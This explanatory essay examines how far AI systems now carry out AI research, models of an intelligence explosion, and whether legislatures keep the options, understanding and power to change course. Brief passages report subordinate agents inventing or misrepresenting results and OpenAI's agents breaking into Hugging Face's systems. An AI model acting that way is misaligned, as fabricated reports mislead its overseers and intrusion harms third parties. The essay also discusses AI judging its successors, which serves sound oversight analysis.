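# How AI systems that help build their successors could change what people can later choose

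## What does it take for people to have a choice later?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, including most of the programming at some leading companies, so each generation helps to build the next. A successor system is one that earlier AI systems partly or wholly developed. AI R&D automation means AI systems taking over research and engineering tasks from people.

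In 1965, before AI systems helped build their successors, the mathematician I. J. Good (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Today the phrase usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether or not that happens, there is still the question of whether citizens and governments in 2030 or 2040 will be able to make collective decisions about AI and their own societies, as they can today.

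### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The best known are large language models, which are neural networks that use a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn input text into an output. Developers gather data, run a training procedure that automatically adjusts the weights, test the resulting model and release it, usually repeating some of these steps several times.

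The data are largely text and code from the internet, plus demonstrations by human experts. First, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. The procedure repeats this many times, using an enormous amount of compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some of the scoring is for conduct rather than skill. The developer describes how the model should behave in a document that companies call a "spec" or "constitution", and rewards behaviour that fits it.

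In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls a trained model "grown more than designed". He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but have no description of how it works overall that they fully understand. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing. They measure what the model can do and look for dangerous skills and misconduct, then decide who may use it and with what safeguards.

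Earlier models can help at nearly every step. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from the companies, government and universities. By then developers were using language models at massive scale in place of human judges to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training. One participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which future models practise, which was far more than he could have made by himself.

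Models also write and repair the code that runs the training. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two or three days. Before proposed changes are added to the company's code, another Claude checks them for defects.

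Pachocki notes that when developers train a model to follow its spec or constitution, an AI system usually evaluates the model's behaviour. So if a society wanted a model to follow its rules, another model would usually judge during training whether it did.

AI companies say that people still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI R&D into six phases, borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used AI agents (systems that act on a computer over many steps) more in all the categories, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI writes that people still set the priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

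### Tool, delegate, designer

An AI system can contribute to its successor at three distinct levels. At the lowest, a person does the task and uses the system as a tool for parts of it, as Anthropic's staff did around 2023 to 2025 when they copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into a text editor.

Under delegation, a person sets the goal and the system chooses the method, working for hours or days before someone checks the result. OpenAI claims to have reached this stage with what it calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In April 2026, Anthropic published an example closer to full delegation. Humans chose an open problem in AI safety (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rubric, and a group of agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. Most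 delegation is less complete. At OpenAI, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

At the highest degree, AI systems decide what the successor should be and build it without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

These degrees overlap. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't draw a clear line between helping researchers and replacing them, because the workflows mix both. The automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would be somewhere between a delegate and a designer. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. Which degree it actually fits depends on whether its supervisors could reject its questions for good reasons of their own, and whether they could continue the work with the system switched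 off.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for all of this, which causes confusion. Anthropic uses it in the strict sense, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with no human involvement. Other companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In that article, Elon Musk says of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but adds that the process is not fully automated. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly spoke in October 2026 of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning researchers and models working together; the source is *2027*, on the personal blog The Random Archivist. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loose definition, but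 nobody has publicly shown it in the strict sense.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Under delegation, the fairest answer is probably a company, including its staff, money, chips and models. Companies have always used their products to improve their products. But this answer no longer holds once the staff don't choose anything.

### Options, understanding and power

For a later public to have a choice, it needs options that are actually available, enough understanding to tell them apart, and the power to carry out a decision. None of the works cited here proposes these three conditions of choice, but they help sort arguments that often sound alike while concerning different conditions. OpenAI says that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", which mostly concerns understanding. Anthropic wants the world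 to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but adds that a credible pause would require ways to verify that competitors have stopped. Those would still have to be built, so the option exists in principle but the power to use it well is missing.

Authority, the recognised right to decide something, is different from the capability to bring it about. A working state usually has both, so it is easy to overlook that one can exist without the other. A parliament may keep all its legal powers over AI while gradually losing access to the experts, hardware and fallback systems it needs to use them. This can happen without anyone intending it or amending the constitution. A company can also have capability without authority, as when it changes how a model answers millions of people though nobody has given it the right to decide what they hear.

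Even someone who thinks the current alarm is overdone can accept the distinction. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a Hyperdimensional essay written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to bans on useful work. It also insists that humans must remain in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and supports laws to that end.

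### A legislature in 2030

Suppose that in 2030 a national legislature wants to withdraw a widely used model that handles benefit claims, drafts hospital letters and maintains much of the software in the country's banks. Members object to how it advises people on contested moral questions, and they want its successor trained under a different constitution. The bill passes with a large majority, and the legislature clearly has the authority to pass it. To replace the model, the legislature would need more than votes and legal authority.

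To be able to withdraw an AI model, people would need a working alternative on the day it goes. This could be another model, or clerks and programmers who still know how to do the job. If the other models on the market descend from the same line, or if the clerks have retired, there may be no working alternative, even if a bill provides for one. Training a replacement also takes time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier training run can currently last three months or more, not counting preparation and testing.

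The legislature would need people who understand the system and who don't all work for its maker. They would have to find out which parts of the old training produced the advice that members disliked, and whether the new rules would change it. This is already hard, and Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. Someone would also have to ask which AI system will score the successor against its new constitution. If the withdrawn model or a closely related one does the scoring, the legislature will have changed the rules but not the system that judges whether the successor follows them.

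The third need is compute, which is expensive. Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Few legislatures could afford a frontier model of their own, so most would have to persuade or compel a company that already has the hardware, quite possibly one in another country.

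Finally, the company, the data centres, and the ministries and banks that built their work around the model would have to comply. Even if they follow the letter of the law, it may achieve little, because they can move the work to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power given to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in the workloads it analysed, but increased use by other classes made up about 85 percent of the drop. This is not evidence of evasion, since the safety restriction was never meant to leave hardware idle. But a law that names one model would probably lead to the same shift, and the legislature would have to decide whether it objects to that model or to a whole way of training.

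The legislature may have all of this and its members may still be unwilling to act. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that there might be mechanisms for reversing course which people prove collectively unwilling to use, because very cheap and very capable AI would offer so much. That is not necessarily a loss of choice. If members could withdraw the model with bearable consequences and vote to keep it, they have made a choice, even if a poor one. It is less clear that they have a choice if they keep it because the hospitals would otherwise close. The boundary between an option that is hard to take and one that is missing is blurred, and much of the disagreement about later choice is about where to draw it.

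### What roads and power grids already do

Ordinary technologies also limit what later generations can choose. A city that spread out along its motorways cannot switch to trams within one term of office, whatever its voters want. Japan still runs the east of the country at 50 hertz and the west at 60, because in the 1890s utilities in Tokyo and Osaka bought generators from different countries. Later governments had the authority to unify the grid, but each found it too expensive. If AI does no more than this, the problem is a familiar one, and the legislature of 2030 will be in roughly the same position as those governments, with the authority to change course but only slowly or at great expense.

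Feedback loops existed before AI. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which power the tools for designing better chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the systems contribute, as they substitute for people in a growing share of the tasks. That would be a difference of degree. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see an even smaller change, comparing the use of AI tools in research to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

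The comparison with roads and grids holds up fairly well for options and compute, which are matters of cost and ownership that societies have some practice with. It holds up less well for understanding. Japan's engineers know exactly what unifying the grid would involve. An AI system, unlike a grid, can help design its replacement and report on whether the replacement works. Ministers have always depended on officials who know more than they do, even for advice on reforming the civil service, but they can dismiss those officials and hire others. If AI systems did all the research and few people had practised it for years, there might be nobody to hire. So the difference looks like one of degree while people choose the goals and can still judge the results, but it comes close to one of kind if they can no longer do so.

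Five mechanisms could limit what people can later choose. AI development may become so fast that successors replace a model before a legislature finishes deliberating about it. People who no longer do the research may lose the understanding they need to check it or resume it. A successor may inherit traits that nobody chose from the models that helped train it. If compute can replace researchers, whoever owns most of it may gain power over everyone who has to ask for access. Governments and firms that need less human labour may have less reason to listen to the people who used to supply it.

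## How much of AI development do AI systems now do?

The strength of these five mechanisms depends on how much of AI development people have already handed over to AI systems. No single number measures this. Companies and researchers have looked at lines of code, hours of agent time, finished tasks and the pace at which new models improve, and their results range from zero to more than 80 percent. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to measure and published the results themselves.

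Separating the execution of research from the choice of its direction resolves much of the disagreement. Execution is work whose purpose someone has already set, such as writing a program, running an experiment or finding out why it crashed. Choosing the direction means deciding which question deserves the effort, what would count as an answer and when to give up. AI systems now do much of the execution. There is little evidence that they can choose directions well, and some evidence suggests they cannot.

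### Code and agent hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its method of tracing lines to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

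The share of lines credited to Claude doesn't show which lines mattered or how much the total has grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code is not credited to Claude, that fifth is still 1.6 times the 2024 total, so the amount of code not credited to Claude may not have shrunk. Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

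Staff estimates are no more reliable. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected to the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

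OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the people's total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. But an hour of running time does not necessarily produce an hour of useful work, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the 3.1 as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to agents.

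According to OpenAI, several of its teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This is less precise than some of OpenAI's other observations, but it may be better evidence of a change in daily work.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI systems look strongest when a person has fixed the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. Anthropic asks every new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

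The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. The human figure is only the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not the most a person could achieve. The test shows the change between models fairly well, because they all started from the same code.

In the AI safety project of April 2026, which studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the agents also had a score to improve. The score was the percentage of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

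Eight hundred hours is twenty ordinary working weeks, so the two sides did not put in equal effort, though $18,000 is a low price for that much research. The more serious weakness is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method can score very well without solving the problem the score is meant to measure, and someone has to notice when that happens.

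OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern is also about carrying out research tasks. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher days, but OpenAI counts only well-defined tasks that the system does under human direction, so people still choose the problems. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but it used another AI system to judge success and could count only tasks with a clear outcome.

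### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, won 64 percent.

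Anthropic had chosen moments when the human's decision left room for improvement, so 64 percent does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. As a check on the judge, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions were either weak or strong, and the model won at these rates, it would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still a sign of progress, because both models were tested on the same moments.

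Those were single steps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out a whole open-ended project. In what they call a shadow evaluation, the researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then had that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

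They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables stop resembling the data it can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

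The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

Both authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them quickly when they failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which the author Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts,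 often for the same faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the data-shift experiment with a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures. But they could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The experiment is good evidence about how agents performed in mid-2026, but it only weakly indicates how they will perform in 2027.

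Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI system with poor judgement could still do most of the work that advances the field. This is a strong argument about the pace of progress, but it has less bearing on what people can later choose, because the small part of the work that sets the direction also determines what the successor is for, and people still do that part.

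### What "leads" means

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, meant to cover all of the company's research. It rates research tasks by how much of each one Claude does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, a system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

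Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none of it was at AL5.

The word "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role. The leader of a project normally decides what it is for, but at AL4 a person still writes the prompt and supervises the work. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If Claude had gradually taken over more of many tasks, and many of them crossed from AL3 to AL4 in the same half-year, the index would jump even though each task had changed only a little.

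Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its method. The company drew on internal records such as Slack messages, so work that left few traces may have counted for less, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company names the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the index would be too high. A consistent bias would distort the trend less than the level, but only if the same model did the rating throughout. For now, the 26 percent is best treated as one company's rough estimate. It should not be compared with the 80 percent of merged code, which measures something else.

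### Has development become faster?

If AI systems do so much of the work, models should be improving faster. The public had little evidence about this beyond the companies' own statements until November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

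The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025, this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

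METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. This figure is a share of the extra speed rather than of the work. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI assistance would account for about 0.8 of the added unit.

Anthropic's own figures had been below a doubling. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 from about six weeks earlier put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. An outsider who judged only by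 the models on sale would therefore have seen less acceleration, or perhaps none. It is too early to say that the doubled pace will last, because METR's estimate covers a single year and relies on the latest models it includes.

Progress may also have been slower on messier work than on the tests, which contain tasks that software can grade easily. The earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would make the later one look faster by comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact the text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.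 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much".

Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason to be cautious about any estimate based on individual output.

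METR's interviews also support the distinction between execution and direction. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. AI systems can apparently help double the pace of development while people still choose its direction.

### What people still decide

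By the companies' own account, people still make the decisions that frame the work. The measurements above do not cover how often a manager turns down a plan that an agent drafted, so some of these decisions may be less independent than they look. In the order in which they come up in a project, they are:

1. People choose the goal. In Anthropic's AI safety project they picked the problem, and at OpenAI they set the research priorities. This takes more of their time than it used to, since Anthropic says that working with capable models has produced far more ideas than its staff can pursue.

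2. People set the compute budget. Agents can spend money and machine time within a limit, but they have not been good at it. Both of the Opus agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with over half of their model credit unspent, even though their own reviewers were still rejecting the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same credit in just over two days and left itself almost nothing for writing.

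3. People write the scoring rules. This may be the most consequential choice in any project that agents carry out by themselves, because they will pursue whatever earns a high score. AI systems increasingly apply the rules, however. When Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, another Claude made that judgement.

4. People decide which results to trust. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. But the AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, so they were better at spotting faults than at seeing how much the faults mattered.

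5. People decide on release. They also decide whether to scale a system up or stop work on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and resumed some of its other work under stronger controls.

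## Could AI development outpace the institutions that decide about it?

Companies can set a research goal or approve a release within days or weeks. The public usually needs years to have a say, because people have to notice a problem, argue about it, vote and write rules. Some options are lost in that time. Once somebody has built a certain kind of system, for example, a parliament can no longer decide whether it should be built. It can only restrict or withdraw the system, and by then it may be regulating a model that nobody uses any more. How often decisions come too late depends on how fast AI development is, and above all on whether it keeps getting faster.

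### Good's argument as an equation

Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better ones, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumes each new machine can do the same in turn. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something the machines cannot supply. Progress slows if each improvement is so much harder than the last that even a better machine needs longer to find it.

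Chan and colleagues express this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, roughly how much developers can get out of a fixed amount of hardware, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the labour doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but adds less if λ is lower, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out as the software improves.

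While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E depends on A. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million, based on estimates by Chan and colleagues that the chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

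When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though machines do all the research and their number keeps growing.

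### Nine doublings and a legislative term

To estimate how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

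The table compares this with two other cases that start with the same 4.5 months. Their figures come from simple arithmetic, and the values in the last row are illustrative, not anyone's estimate.

| Case | r | Each later doubling takes | Nine doublings take | The ninth alone takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | about 17 months | about two weeks |
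| Today's pace continues | 1 | as long as the last | about 40 months | 4.5 months |
| Fading progress (λ = 0.8, β = 1) | 0.8 | 115% as long as the last | about 75 months | nearly 14 months |

Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms. If full automation began on the day they took office, and the first row were right, all nine doublings would be over with seven months of the term left. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal, which is longer than two House terms. The duties for high-risk uses apply later. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

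At today's pace, the nine doublings take 40 months, so a law that takes 52 months is already slower than the technology. An intelligence explosion would make this problem much worse, because in the accelerating case the doublings take only a third as long as the law. Of the three cases, only fading progress would give the EU time to finish before the ninth doubling.

Legislatures can move faster in an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of its introduction, but by then the emergency was already obvious. An intelligence explosion would be harder to recognise at first. After twelve months, the equation gives about 3.7 doublings if progress is accelerating, 2.7 if it continues at today's pace and 2.4 if it is fading. With measurements as rough as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, a legislature could easily mistake 3.7 doublings for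 2.7. If it waited a year for clear evidence and progress was accelerating, it would have about five months left before the ninth doubling.

### Do the estimates hold up?

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate's data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. Their central values in the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90 percent probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

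Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of people who published in each subfield as a rough proxy for research labour. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, mainly benefit large models, so past gains may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Other omissions could make the true value higher. For example, most of the estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

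The average estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd. Ord and several other researchers who use the equation assume that λ cannot exceed 1, since doubling the number of researchers should not more than double their productivity. If λ is really 1 but the ratio r is right, nine doublings take about 21 months instead of 17, which would make little difference to a legislature. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears (both results are arithmetic). The 17-month figure therefore shows what could happen if the central estimates are right, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

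### Chips for experiments

The equation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments, or they might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and labour from 2014 to 2024, as compute became far cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, the two can probably replace each other. If they keep buying them in similar proportions, they probably need both. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute, and an intelligence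 explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted compute directly. They then counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model that compute could run. Each of these experiments needed more compute as frontier models grew, and the elasticity came out at about zero. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They sometimes can, but nobody knows to what extent.

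Neither figure deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better data, it also assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took up 10 percent.

A shortage of compute might slow AI development only after it had become too fast for a parliament to keep up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which research needs both compute and labour. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That rules out endless acceleration, but a year's progress at today's pace would still take only about twelve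 days.

Hardware can also slow progress in more ordinary ways. In Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Helen Toner points out that AI companies have to split their data centres between paying customers, training and open-ended research, so high customer demand slows research in the short term. Newer models also still need more compute to train than their predecessors, so progress depends on building data centres. Local communities already have some control over that construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But blocking a data centre doesn't stop companies from running better software on the chips they already own.

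### Tasks that resist automation

AI systems may speed up some parts of research but not others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which building a model requires two processes, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. If each accounts for half the cost, even an infinite improvement in that one only halves the total. The result is a "growth spurt", which ends once nearly all the remaining cost lies in the process that AI cannot improve. Some processes are also close to their natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, research can at most double that.

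Hindustan Times gives the example of a company that wants a collection of undigitised scientific papers. An AI system may soon write all the company's code, but it could be longer before it can negotiate with the collection's owner. The poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found would be a more serious bottleneck, because weak decisions about what to try affect everything that follows.

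Chan and colleagues answer that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. They rely on a theoretical model by other economists, which includes automated hardware research as well as software. Nobody has measured which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will slow the rest, so the model shows only that an explosion is possible in principle.

### Time for each generation

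Long training runs also limit progress, because a successor cannot help with research until it has been trained. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so runs could keep getting shorter. Small models provide some evidence for this. In 2019, OpenAI needed 168 hours and 32 chips to train GPT-2. According to Hindustan Times, the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a roughly equal model in three hours on eight chips this year, and cut this to just over two hours after months of further work. He then gave the task to an AI agent, which reduced the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes in another five.

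The agent's gains were impressive but shrank quickly, and the model's abilities stayed roughly the same. Frontier developers want each model to be better than the last, and so far they have used more compute for each one despite gains in efficiency. They can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though it is unclear how far that can go.

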